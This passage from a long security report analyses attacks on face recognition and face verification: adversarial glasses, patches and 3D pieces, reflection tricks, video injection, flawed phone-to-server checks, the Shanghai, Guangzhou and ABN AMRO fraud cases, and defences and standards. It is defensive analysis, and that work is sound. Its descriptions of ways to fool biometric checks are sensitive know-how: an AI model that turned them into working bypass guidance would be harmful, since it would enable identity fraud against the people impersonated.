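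The camera alters the pattern again through lens distortion, sensor noise, colour correction and compression. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) conclude in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to hide identity in images, that patterns designed without a model of these steps are much less successful after realistic capture. A printed pattern also can't be adjusted when the light changes.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues first used an image generator to add their face-paint patterns to photographs, and the most effective pattern cut the average accuracy of ten open matchers to 26%. They then painted it on 20 volunteers, as part of a test with 1,120 photographs. With this pattern, average accuracy was 80%, compared with 99.5% for bare faces and 95% for a random painted pattern. Optimising the pattern therefore accounted for about 15 percentage points of the drop, and paint of any kind for about five.

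The matchers varied widely around that average. The two FaceNet models fell to 49% and 55%, while five of the ten matchers stayed above 90%. Even with those five, the paint moved scores towards the threshold, so a stricter threshold would have rejected more of the painted volunteers. Several painted volunteers said that Face ID wouldn't unlock their phones. A strict threshold may be the cause, as Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest, but Face ID also uses infrared, and the paint may have looked unlike skin in the infrared image.

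### The eyeglass frames of 2016

In Sharif and colleagues' physical tests, three of the paper's authors wore frames with a printed pattern and stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without exterior windows. The team had trained the two networks it attacked, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143, and had full access to both. These networks matched each face to the likeliest person on a fixed list, whereas a payment system compares a face with one stored vector.

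Concealment succeeded in 80% to 100% of the images. The 80% came from a man who wore glasses in his training pictures. Frames of the normal size never hid him from the smaller network, and he needed a pair that covered 10% of the picture. Impersonation was less even. Each wearer tried to pass as one randomly chosen target per network:

| Wearer and target | People on the list | Recognised as the target | Same, with a threshold |
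|---|---|---|---|
| First man as Milla Jovovich | 10 | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| Woman as a male co-author | 10 | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| Second man as Clive Owen | 10 | 16.1% | 0% |
| First man as John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Woman as Colin Powell | 143 | 16.2% | 0% |
| Second man as Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

The last column is closer to a real access system, which would reject a best match that scored below a threshold. The thresholds used here rejected all ordinary impostors on the smaller network and all but 0.4% on the larger one, while accepting about 92% of genuine images. Four of the six impersonations still worked, two of them as often as before. So a network that almost never mistook one person for another by accident could do so every time when the attacker wore suitable glasses. The two failures also matter, because a thief usually needs to impersonate one particular person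 and can't switch from Colin Powell to an easier target such as Carson Daly.

Each percentage comes from 30 to 50 photographs taken in one session, so even a result of 100% applies to only one wearer in one room. The tests did not include liveness detection.

In a separate experiment, the team attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service, with only black-box access. It tried four pairs of people, three times each, and every attempt succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. A limit on queries would therefore have to be very tight to stop such a search. Because the team altered image files and didn't print any glasses, the experiment doesn't show whether any of the patterns would have worked on a face in front of a camera.

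### RealAI's glasses and the 19 phones

In January 2021 RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, reported a much more practical result. *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) describes how the team used an algorithm to generate a pattern for the eye area from a photograph of the phone's owner, then stuck a print of it onto a pair of glasses. The team tried the glasses on 20 phones and within 15 minutes unlocked 19, all Android models from the five leading Chinese brands, including a flagship released the month before. The other phone, an iPhone 11, stayed locked. The team also passed face checks in government and financial apps, and opened a bank account online in the owner's name.

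Kang doesn't say how many attempts each phone took. It's also unclear how much the algorithm contributed, because a print of somebody's eyes already copies part of their face and might, even without optimisation, fool a matcher that relies heavily on that region. Two later reposts of the story disagree about what was printed. 21CTO's *How Tsinghua Researchers Unlocked 19 Chinese Smartphones in 15 Minutes* describes a print of the target's face, especially the eye region. BestHub's *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses* describes a calculated pattern that maximises similarity to the victim's eyes. Both could be true if the team started with an image of the real eyes and then adjusted it.

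Repeating the test with an unaltered print of the same eyes would settle this. Kang mentions no such comparison, but Kaznacheev and colleagues made a similar one for concealment. In digital tests, they pasted a strip of another person's forehead, without any optimisation, onto faces from a standard collection. This hid the person from FaceNet 68% of the time, compared with 86% for their optimised patch. On ArcFace, a stronger matcher, the plain strip worked 6% of the time and the optimised patch 81%. The effect of copying part of another person's face can therefore depend heavily on the matcher.

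Some of the 19 phones might also have unlocked for an ordinary photograph, as 64% of the models in the later British consumer tests did. For those phones, the glasses would show little that a printed photo would not. But the wearer's own nose, mouth and jaw were still visible, so the matchers must have weighted the eye region heavily. The result is good evidence that these phones accepted a partial disguise on a living, moving person, but weaker evidence that they were fooled by an adversarial example.

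The iPhone probably resisted the attack more because of its sensors than because of a more robust network. The security firm IOActive (2025) tested a range of commercial phones whose face unlock used only a flat colour image from the selfie camera. If the Android phones RealAI tested worked the same way, a flat print could change everything their matchers measured. On the iPhone, the print would have barely changed the depth map, and it may have looked quite different in infrared.

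### Patterns with the shape of a face

In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023), Yang, Liu and colleagues, including RealAI researchers, addressed the weakness of flat patterns by printing coloured 3D pieces that cover part of the wearer's face. In their comparison images, flat patterns stand out to depth and infrared cameras, while the 3D pieces look much more like a real face.

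The search adjusts both the shape and the colour of the piece. Moving thousands of surface points separately tends to produce a piece that exploits the quirks of one network and fails on others. Yang and colleagues instead describe the face with a statistical model that starts from an average face and adds common variations in shape, expression and colouring. The search then adjusts only 224 numbers, and every result still resembles a possible human face. The resulting pieces fooled other matchers more often, apparently because different matchers respond more similarly to real facial features than to odd textures.

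The search also starts from the victim's own shape and colouring, so the finished piece is partly a copy and partly an adversarial example. Unlike the masks in the previous section, it covers only part of the face and is adjusted after the initial copying.

Yang and colleagues tested recognition services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent, four commercial liveness services, two phones and two door-access systems. They used 50 physical attacker-and-victim pairs, compared with 3 to 30 for the seven earlier methods they list. By their account, none of those seven had been tested against both commercial recognition and commercial liveness detection. They report that the pieces misled the recognition services, passed liveness checks, and opened both phones and access systems. The phone and door results are the most informative because a face that unlocks a device has passed every check, while passing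 one company's matcher and another's liveness check separately doesn't guarantee passing both at once. Some of the devices had several kinds of sensor, so extra sensors alone didn't stop the attack.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, had already shown that an outsider can attack a commercial service through transfer. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* reproduces the record from MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE's security team used a valid account to access a face identification service. The team optimised visual patterns on a stand-in model, averaging over physical conditions as in the formula above, then used a physical pattern to make the service report a chosen wrong identity. PromptRiskDB dates this to 2020 and labels it an exercise, so nobody lost money or gained entry. The record doesn't name the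 vendor or give a success rate, so it shows only that the full attack worked at least once on a commercial product.

### A forehead patch on ten people

Kaznacheev and colleagues also tested their patch physically, on ten people who wore it on their foreheads and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. The team counted the video frames in which the matcher ranked someone else as a closer match than the wearer. The patch is meant only to conceal the wearer's identity, and the same design is used for every wearer.

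The team designed the patch on ArcFace, which misidentified people in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which played no part in the design, did so in 92% to 99%. That higher rate shouldn't all be credited to transfer, because FaceNet seems to perform badly with anything on the forehead. In the digital tests, a plain grey rectangle hid people from FaceNet 16% to 24% of the time, compared with about 2% for ArcFace, and the unoptimised strip of forehead hid them far more often. The physical results cover only the optimised patch, so they can't separate the effect of its design from the effect of covering skin.

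Success rates per frame also overstate how well a disguise hides its wearer. A surveillance system may see someone in dozens of frames and needs to recognise them in only one. At 65% per frame, a wearer would stay hidden through three independent frames only 27% of the time. Neighbouring frames are far from independent, so the real figure would be higher, but it falls as the person keeps walking. Extra frames help an impersonator, who may need only one good one.

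### Light instead of print

Unlike a printed pattern, light can be adjusted during the attack. In *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used glasses with a small infrared laser that shines into the camera and changes the recorded face but is invisible to people nearby. They give an example of an 80% success rate within eight seconds. Given full access to the system, their method also calculates which attackers could pass as which targets. This makes their results hard to compare with those of Sharif and colleagues, who chose targets at random.

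Some older light attacks no longer work against newer detectors. Wang and colleagues tested two newer detectors on published pictures of LED glasses that had once hidden faces from detection software, and both found the faces easily.

*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) used a theatrical trick from the nineteenth century. A sheet of glass between the camera and a person's face reflected a picture of a second person's face, so the camera recorded a blend of the two. The attack requires no calculated pattern and no access to the model. It is closer to laying a faint copy of one face over another than to an adversarial example in the strict sense.

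Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that the attack defeats both liveness detection and matching, but the "live" faces in their experiment were pictures on a laptop screen. Showing a picture on a screen is itself a presentation attack, and the three liveness models passed 90% to 95% of these pictures as genuine before the team added any reflection. At full strength, the reflection left one model's pass rate almost unchanged and lowered those of the other two to 80% and 89%. The experiment shows that the three models are poor at detecting screens, but it provides very little evidence about whether a reflection would help a real person get past them.

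The matching results also need careful interpretation, because Fitzsimmons and Czajka set the threshold at a false match rate of 5% and then 1%. Those settings would let in one in 20 or one in 100 ordinary strangers, far more than a payment system would allow.

| Matcher | Accepted as the intended target, FMR 5% | Accepted as a third person, FMR 5% | Accepted as the intended target, FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
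| MagFace | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 0% | 5.5% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 0% | 7.3% |
| VGG-Face | 6.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% |
| ArcFace | 6.7% | 25.3% | 0% |

Most of the matches behind ArcFace's headline figure of about 33% were with someone who was neither the original person nor the target. Such a match might open a door if the system searches a list of staff, but it wouldn't let an attacker charge a chosen victim. At a false match rate of 5%, the best rate for matching the intended target is less than twice what a random stranger would achieve. The results at 1% are stronger evidence, because buffalo_l matched the altered face to the target about seven times as often as the threshold should allow. MagFace resisted best, but it also rejected 15% of genuine comparisons.

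The team argues that tests with human subjects would not change its conclusions. That seems doubtful, because the team made the reflection relatively stronger by dimming the laptop picture, and it could not dim a real face in the same way. It also did not test any camera that measures depth.

### Defences inside the model

A defence must withstand *adaptive* attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and accounts for it when searching for an image that causes an error. Many defences have failed against such attacks. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences for image recognition. Seven relied mainly on making the attacker's calculation harder to carry out, and left the model's errors in place. The researchers changed the calculation and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. None of the nine protected a face matcher, but the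 method applies to any neural network.

**Adversarial training** adds attacks to the training pictures. If *θ* stands for the network's weights, *P* for the set of patterns used in training and *L* for the size of the network's error, the developer looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{p\in P}\ L_\theta(x,p)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the worst pattern for the current network, and the outer part adjusts the network to withstand it. This approach held up comparatively well in the 2018 study, but it isn't guaranteed to work, because the inner search may miss the worst pattern and the attacker may use something outside *P*. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face matchers, compares attacks that alter pixels with attacks that use accessories, and warns that robustness to one kind may not carry over to the other. A matcher trained on patterned glasses could still fail against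 a 3D piece on the cheek. Yang and colleagues propose adding their own pieces to the training data, which would extend *P* but still leave some possible attacks outside it.

A system can also check for something covering the face and ask the user to remove it. This works well at a payment terminal, where removing glasses takes a few seconds, but poorly for a watchlist, since the people on it won't cooperate. After its phone tests, RealAI recommended adding a module that checks for adversarial examples. Such a detector is another neural network, so an adaptive attacker can search for a pattern that raises the matcher's score without triggering the detector. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors this way in 2017. Patterns that imitate skin, like the 3D pieces, are harder to flag without also stopping customers with a bandage or heavy make-up.

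Cleaning the image before matching has a similar weakness. Wei and colleagues note that noise-removal software may also remove an adversarial patch. But an attacker who runs the same software while designing the patch can look for patterns that survive it.

**Combining different models** forces an attacker to fool several at once. Suppose a pattern fools one matcher 30% of the time and a second matcher 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, it would fool both 6% of the time. If the second matcher erred only when the first did, it would fool both 20% of the time. The real figure usually lies between these because attacks on one model can transfer to another, and an adaptive attacker raises it by optimising against all the models together. Models that differ greatly should help more. For example, the paint that hid about half the faces from FaceNet left five other matchers still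 scoring above 90%.

The rule for combining models depends on the threat. A system guarding against impersonation should accept a face only if every model agrees, while one guarding against concealment should report a match if any model finds one. Each rule makes the other attack easier, so a door system needs the first rule to admit staff and the second to screen for banned visitors.

**Certified robustness** is the only one of these defences that comes with a proof. One version divides the face into many small views and matches each separately. Suppose there are 20 views, a patch of the permitted size can touch at most six, and the system accepts a person when 15 views match. A stranger whose bare face matches in eight views can reach 14 at most. No adaptive attack can beat this within the stated limits, because the patch can affect at most six views, whatever its pattern.

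The proof only holds for patches up to a certain size, though, so it doesn't cover a larger patch or a full mask. Nor does it protect against a photograph of the victim, which matches in all 20 views. The proof also assumes that the views stay in the same places. If the patch misleads the software that finds the eyes and lines up the face, it can shift all 20 at once. The system also rejects a genuine customer whose scarf covers six views, because only 14 are left, and a small view of a cheek contains much less information about identity than a whole face. For a payment terminal that can prompt customers to uncover their faces, the proof may not be worth that loss of accuracy.

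## Video fed in place of the camera

Printed photographs, masks and patterned glasses only work if a real camera records them. An injection attack replaces the camera's output, so the camera never records the fake and may not switch on. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, the US government's rules for checking people's identities when they open an account, places the attack anywhere between the point of capture and the comparison. An algorithm on a server or an employee watching a video call can do the comparison.

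Injecting a video differs from playing the same video on a tablet held up to the phone. With the tablet, the phone's camera films a screen, so the footage shows the flatness and other traces described earlier. An injected video doesn't pass through a second camera, so it has none of these traces, and checks that depend on how light from a real object reaches the sensor have nothing to examine.

Checks on the content of the video still apply. If the app asks the user to blink, the face in the injected video has to blink. NIST says liveness detection gives some protection, because the attacker must both get the video into the system and make it convincing, but can't address every case.

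A good sensor on the customer's phone doesn't help much either. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* that apps which send a face to a server for checking don't use the iPhone's depth camera. The attacker can also claim to be the victim from their own phone, after taking as long as they like to prepare it.

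Adversarial examples too faint to survive printing, like the digital-only changes in the 2016 eyeglass study, could also work when injected, because the file skips the printer and the lens. The app's own resizing and compression would still alter it, however. The criminals in the cases below didn't need adversarial examples because they had photographs of the people they were impersonating.

### The Shanghai tax invoices

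Starting in 2018, two people in Shanghai, whom prosecutors named only as Wu and Zhou, fooled the face check on a government tax platform. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the group bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, shook their heads, blinked and opened their mouths. During the check, the camera on a specially prepared phone stayed off, and the platform received the video instead and, according to one suspect, accepted that the person was in front of the camera.

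Many apps of the period required the same few movements every time, so a criminal could prepare them all in advance. The matcher in this case presumably worked correctly, since the video did show the person whose identity the group was using, but the system failed because it accepted a video file as live camera footage.

The group had registered a shell company, and passing the face check let it issue false tax invoices to clients. Chinese authorities use tax invoices to track payments and detect tax evasion. A false invoice can let a client claim an expense it never had and pay less tax.

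*The Living Dead* (Wang, Luo and Lau, 2023), a conference talk on the security of face-checking software, dates the prosecution to 2020. A later summary of cases by prosecutors in Hongkou, the district that brought the charges, gives the outcome. According to Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, the court jailed two people and fined them up to 70,000 yuan (about $10,800) for forging facial identification to issue false invoices. Zhu doesn't give names or prison terms, but the district, offence and sum match.

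That sum is often misreported. The invoices had a total face value of about 500 million yuan, or $76 million, which is the size of the sales that didn't happen. The seller of a false invoice earns a fee, and the state loses the tax that the client avoids. If clients avoided tax worth 13% of the face value, for example, the state would have lost 65 million yuan, or about $10 million. Neither news report gives the actual tax loss or the pair's earnings. However, a fact sheet from MITRE (2023) describes "losses of over $77 million", and MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI still says the pair fraudulently collected $77 million.

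The fact sheet also calls the method an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system. That is true in the broad sense of an attack by an adversary, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attackers used an adversarial example. The case is therefore poor evidence that criminals use optimised patterns to fool face-matching models.

### The Guangzhou videos

BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes a case that the Guangzhou Internet Court publicised. A man named Zheng bought photographs matched to particular identity-card numbers for 15 to 20 yuan each. Three others, Ren, Dai and Chen, bought personal information from Zheng's group for 50 to 100 yuan per photo and used AI software to make videos of the faces nodding and blinking. They used the videos to unblock accounts and pass apps' real-name checks.

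The court found all four guilty of illegally handling more than 2,000 pieces of personal information and sentenced them to 12 to 14 months in prison, plus fines. They illegally made a little over $15,000, or about $7.50 per item. That is roughly what they charged for a photograph, so the money probably came from selling data and passing face recognition checks for customers, not from emptying bank accounts. BTW Media warns that such videos could open a victim's payment accounts, but doesn't report that these four stole money that way.

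It's also uncertain whether this was an injection attack. The article describes how the group made the videos but not how the videos reached the apps, and someone could have played them on a screen in front of a real phone. Injection seems more likely because the method closely resembles the Shanghai one.

By 2023 such equipment was for sale. Wang and colleagues found sellers offering identity-document photographs with good headshots for $5 a set and a prepared phone for $250. They also mention two young men who deceived a Chinese bank's face check in 2019 and created 76 fake accounts.

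### A server that believes the phone

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three places where a face check can happen. Face ID runs entirely on the phone, and a border gate runs the check on equipment the operator guards. A banking app usually splits the work: the phone captures the face, and a server compares it with the stored reference. In the split check, the server is trustworthy, but the phone may belong to the attacker, who can change anything the phone computes or sends.

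It would therefore be safer for the phone to send its whole recording and let the server do all the checking, but many designers avoid this for practical reasons. Wang and colleagues point out that a video of a hundred or more frames is slow to send on a weak mobile signal, compared with one to three still images. Checking on the phone also lets the app ask the user to repeat a failed nod without restarting the whole sequence. Zhang and colleagues also cite the cost of running liveness models for every user and the privacy problem of uploading so much video. The most popular design is a compromise in which the phone performs the main liveness check and sends the server the result and a few pictures.

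The server then has to rely on what the phone reports. Zhang and colleagues found that the app of USAA, an American insurer and bank, asked users to blink but checked the blink only on the phone. An attacker who controlled the phone could skip that step and submit a single photograph of the victim. In other apps, the attacker could pass the liveness check with their own face and have the server match a photograph of someone else. In the T-shirt attacks described earlier, the system also checked one face for liveness and matched another, but here the phone runs the first check and the server runs the second.

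Better models don't close this gap. With the 1% BPCER and 2% FNMR of the earlier example, the attacker's own face passes liveness detection 99% of the time, and the victim's photograph passes matching 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

$$(1-\text{BPCER})\times(1-\text{FNMR})=0.99\times0.98\approx0.97$$

This formula doesn't include the APCER, the rate of missed attacks. Even if the APCER were zero, the attack would still work 97% of the time, because the liveness check receives only video of a living person. Reducing either of the other two error rates would make the attack slightly more reliable.

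### How common the weakness was

Zhang and colleagues collected 43,422 Android apps in May 2021 and found that 2,213 of them, about 5%, split the face check between phone and server. About 95% of those used at least one of 14 leading ready-made components that specialist companies supply to app developers, so a flaw in one component can affect hundreds of apps. The team analysed more than 80 apps, and every one was vulnerable to at least one type of attack. In most cases the attacker needed only a photograph of the victim and an account identifier such as a phone number.

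The team reported detailed results for 12 leading apps, one per component:

| Weakness | Apps affected, of 12 |
|---|---|
| The attacker can replace the camera's output | 12, in theory |
| The live face and the matched face can be different people | 8 |
| The phone can switch to a weaker liveness check | 4 |
| The phone can skip the liveness check altogether | 1 |

The first row is marked "in theory" because the attacker still needs a video good enough to pass whatever liveness checks remain. The eight in the second row should perhaps be nine, because the paper describes this attack on Pingan Jinguanjia, a Chinese insurance app, but doesn't count the app among the eight in its summary.

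Alipay and WeChat were among the 12. Alipay used random prompts and verified the pictures on its server, but the server also accepted a weaker liveness check that normal users never encountered. Customers could use a face check to log in and to authorise a new payment password, so the researchers warn that an attacker could have taken all of a victim's money. They ran their tests on their own accounts, and all the vendors had fixed the reported flaws by the time the paper appeared.

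WeChat repaired its system three times. At first, its phone app checked liveness well but its server checked it poorly, so the team could substitute a victim's photograph. WeChat then had the phone upload a video as well, and the server confirmed that the video and the pictures showed the same face. But the server didn't check that the face in the video was live, so a video made from a single photograph passed. Next, WeChat added a strong server-side check in which the phone's screen lights the face with a random sequence of colours, but the team found that an attacker who controlled the phone could make the sequence predictable. After the third repair, which also added checks for unusual activity, the researchers considered the attacks very hard, though still possible in principle.

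Wang and colleagues, working independently in Hong Kong, examined 18 Android face-verification components and found that 11 had an insecure design or implementation. *Living a Lie* (2024), a paper from the same research group that also covers 18 components, reports that 802 of 18,096 scanned apps contained a known component. Those 802 apps had more than 100 million downloads between them. Weak components affected about 40% of them, and none of the attacks required a deepfake.

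The 11 out of 18 doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that every app was vulnerable. Their total includes camera replacement, which threatens almost any app on an ordinary phone, while the Hong Kong group counted mistakes in how developers had designed or built the components. The 40% is an estimate of exposure, since an app can add its own protections or introduce new problems. In one banking example, the component supplied an encrypted result for its maker's server to verify, but another company's software, meant to connect apps to the bank securely, used the component unsafely. The speakers blame both companies, because the component's maker had left the unsafe option available.

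*Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026) summarises eight months of research by Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo, published in November 2026. They tested five biometric components and eight banking and financial apps on Android, and all 13 were vulnerable to at least one technique. The summary leaves out how they chose the products, how many attempts each attack took and how much preparation it required. Five components are also too few to give a reliable rate. If only 55% of all components were vulnerable, a random sample of five would still consist entirely of vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. But the result makes it hard to believe that the repairs of 2021 to 2023 solved the problem across the industry.

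### Live face swaps

The Shanghai videos were made before the check began, so an unexpected instruction might have exposed them. A live face swap removes that limitation. As the attacker moves in front of a camera, software replaces their face with the victim's, and the app receives the altered video.

In November 2025 MITRE catalogued a demonstration of this attack by the internal testing team at iProov, which sells face verification. The team targeted the kind of identity check that banks call "know your customer", or KYC. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that the team used publicly available software and an ordinary phone with its built-in restrictions intact. The liveness check did not flag the attempt, and the team completed the process under a fictitious identity.

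MITRE labels the entry an exercise, and it took place in a test environment. It shows that the attack can work against at least one mobile face check, but neither the target's name nor a success rate is public. iProov also benefits commercially when banks worry about injection. The most useful detail is that the attack used an ordinary phone, because many apps check for signs that the user has modified the device as a defense.

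Criminals may find the attack harder than iProov's specialists did. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swapping tools discussed or advertised on criminal forums and social media. It relied on the tools' documentation rather than tests, and found that only five could swap faces live and only three of those could pass the result directly to a verification app. It also reviewed eight tools for replacing a camera's output and judged that most seemed unable to defeat modern checks reliably, partly because the video lagged behind the prompts.

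That review's sample was collected between July 2024 and April 2025, and the tools keep changing. In August 2026, ID Tech Wire (2026) described a newer Android toolkit that can feed an app photographs, recorded video or a remotely controlled stream. The researchers who documented it found no evidence of widespread use. Published reports show that injection works and that criminals have used it, but not what share of fraud it accounts for.

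### Moving the decision to the server

The most direct response is to run the check on the server instead of trusting the phone's result. The server chooses the prompts at random, receives the video, checks it for liveness and matches a face taken from that same video. If the server also ignores any settings the phone sends, the phone can't skip the check, weaken it or substitute a different person.

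Checking the video on a server uses more bandwidth and computing, and it doesn't stop a convincing injected video, because the data the server receives from a camera can look the same as data from a file. The server can then only look for flaws in the fake or issue a challenge that a live face swap handles badly.

### Binding the image to the result

If the phone still does part of the work, the server must verify that nobody changed the images or the result on the way. Encryption alone doesn't guarantee this. Wang and colleagues found components that encrypted the liveness result but didn't tie it to the picture, so an attacker could replace the picture and keep the result.

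A message authentication code, or MAC, can tie them together. It is a short value that only someone with a secret key can compute:

$$\text{tag}=\mathrm{MAC}_k(n,\,M,\,R)$$

Here *k* is the key, *M* the images, *R* the liveness result and *n* a random number that the server has just issued. The server recomputes the tag from what it receives. If anyone has replaced *M* or changed *R*, the two tags won't match. Including *n* prevents an attacker from resending an earlier successful check.

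The protection depends on where the signing key is stored. WeChat's app attached a checksum to each picture, but the researchers could get the app to produce a valid checksum for a substituted picture. A key inside a protected chip is safer, but the chip will sign whatever images reach it, so fake video that enters before the signing step reaches the server with a valid signature.

Ideally the phone would protect the images from the moment the sensor records them, as Apple does for Face ID. Zhang and colleagues recommended such secure cameras but noted that most phones didn't have them. An attacker could still show a mask to a secure camera, so the bank would also need liveness detection.

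### Device attestation

Attestation lets a server check what kind of device is connecting to it. The server sends a random number, and a protected chip in the phone signs it together with a statement about the device, for example that it is running the manufacturer's unmodified operating system. The server then verifies the signature using a trusted key. An attacker who has altered the operating system shouldn't be able to produce a validly signed statement that it is unmodified.

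In practice, some attackers can get past device checks. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers bypassed Google's device-checking services, and none of the apps they tested detected their own specially modified phone. According to ID Tech Wire, the August 2026 toolkit can fake hardware signatures and security profiles. The publication recommends checks based on a fresh random number and the phone's hardware.

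An attestation that the phone is unmodified may also be correct while the video is fake, as it would have been in the iProov exercise. The server would need the attestation to cover the camera or the app's source of video too. A strict attestation requirement also excludes honest customers with old or unusual phones, and it's harder to apply to people who use a web browser on a computer.

### Detecting a virtual camera

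Many injection attacks rely on virtual-camera programs. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) tried to recognise these programs by their behaviour, without analysing the picture. Their system sends the camera requests to change its settings, then records its response and how long it takes. Physical cameras often take longer because their hardware has to respond. No single measurement is reliable across many different devices, so the team trained a model on the combined measurements from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks.

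The system ranks attacks above genuine sessions well overall, but it performs much less well once an operator has to choose a threshold:

| Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Suppose 10,000 genuine customers and 100 attackers use the service. At the first setting, the system stops 90 attackers and rejects 1,460 customers. At the second, it stops nine more attackers but rejects another 5,370 customers. Few banks could accept that, so only the first of the three settings is plausible, and even there about 94% of the people the system rejects are genuine customers.

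The last row is also very uncertain. The team kept a fifth of its data for the final test, which would include about 560 attacks. Since 0.1% of 560 is about half an attack, this row depends almost entirely on the one or two attacks that were hardest to detect. The team says training on more data noticeably improved the results.

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues recommend using the detector as one layer among several. An operator could then choose a lenient threshold and leave the remaining attacks to liveness detection. The detector could also trigger an extra check instead of a rejection. The study covers only browsers and virtual-camera programs, so it doesn't measure protection against other kinds of injection. The team argues that faking the measurements would take more effort than it was worth. That may hold for casual fraud, but the measurements come from the attacker's own machine, and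 a criminal group could spread the effort over many accounts.

### Keeping the face on the phone

Zhang and colleagues recommend using, where possible, a design like that of WeChat's face payment on Android, in which the phone does the face comparison and sends the server only a signed result. The server never receives an image of the face, so an attacker can't fool it by sending a fake video. The attacker would need the owner's phone and a way to fool its camera.

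This doesn't solve the problem of opening an account, because the bank has no earlier link to the phone and needs to compare the applicant's face with an identity document. Customers who change phones also have to register again. After the researchers reported their findings, most vendors kept the split design and combined stronger checks with filters for suspicious requests and a second proof of identity, such as a texted code. These measures can stop a payment even when the face check is fooled.

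### What the rules require

The current US rules, NIST SP 800-63A-4, date from July 2025. They bind companies that check identities under NIST's guidelines, and they treat injection separately from presentation attacks. For remote checks, NIST requires:

- technical controls that increase confidence that a genuine sensor produced the images, such as detecting virtual cameras, modified phones and programs that imitate a phone
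- analysis of all submitted media for signs of forgery, with documented error rates
- authenticated, protected connections for exchanging data

For new applicants, NIST only recommends device attestation or sensor authentication, whereas it requires one or the other at login with central face comparison. The difference makes sense because a returning customer can use a phone already registered with the service, but a new applicant can't. For video calls with an employee, NIST also requires staff training and random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face.

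NIST sets a numerical limit for presentation attacks but not for injection. A remote identity check must have an IAPAR below 7%, measured under the ISO/IEC standard for presentation attacks. For forged media, the company running the check must measure how many fakes its software misses and give the figure to client organisations that ask, but NIST sets no maximum. Two compliant services could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist injection.

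The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099 begins to fill the gap left by the ISO/IEC standard, according to Entrust, a company that sells identity verification. It covers both ways to bypass the capture device and the injected media. A technical specification has less formal standing than a full European standard, although SecurityBrief calls this one a standard. NIST's injection requirements don't make testing under it compulsory.

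ISO has also begun work on an international standard for detecting injection attacks, ISO/IEC 25456. A supplier that claims to meet it should say which draft or edition the laboratory used. The test date also matters because, as Entrust notes, attack techniques change faster than certification cycles.

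## False enrolment and faces used without consent

A bank could secure every step between the camera and its server and still open an account in the wrong name, because a match shows only that two images are similar by the matcher's measure. People who rely on a match usually also assume that the reference image belongs to the named person and that this person agrees to the transaction, but the match score is not evidence of either.

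These three claims can be called match, ownership and consent. At a shop terminal, ownership depends on what happened at enrolment, perhaps years earlier. When someone applies to a bank remotely, the bank has to establish ownership during the application, from an identity document the applicant supplies.

### The ABN AMRO accounts

In 2025 a man opened dozens of accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks. Applicants had to submit a photo of an identity document and a selfie. DutchNews.nl's court report *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* says that some of the documents came from social media. Others came from people who sent a copy of their identity document at the request of someone advertising an Amsterdam flat that, according to iProov (2026), did not exist.

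The scheme ran for months. It came to light when one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. The bank investigated and found the other accounts.

Border police later stopped the man. According to iProov, his car contained dozens of fake IDs and envelopes with debit cards and PINs for several ABN AMRO accounts. He had also asked ChatGPT how to get past the bank's security, and CCTV showed him depositing large sums of cash in the accounts. Criminals also used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which they pose as bank staff on the phone and persuade people to move money.

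In court, the man said he knew nothing about any deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself on his computer for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos at home, and that somebody else had taken over the computer remotely and generated the images. Asked how the original photographs had got onto his phone, he answered, "Maybe via links on Telegram". His account could explain why his face was in the pictures, but not why he had transferred money to some of the accounts or had their debit cards in his car.

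Prosecutors asked for 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, and €6,240 in compensation for the bank. The court had planned to give judgment on 31 March 2026 but ordered more investigation instead. On 17 June it imposed the prison term prosecutors had requested, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), a summary of a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS. It also ordered him to pay more than €13,000 in compensation, over twice what they had sought, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). Reports of the sentence put the number of accounts at 47, while those of the March hearing put it at 46, perhaps because the extra investigation found another.

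### Which picture he altered

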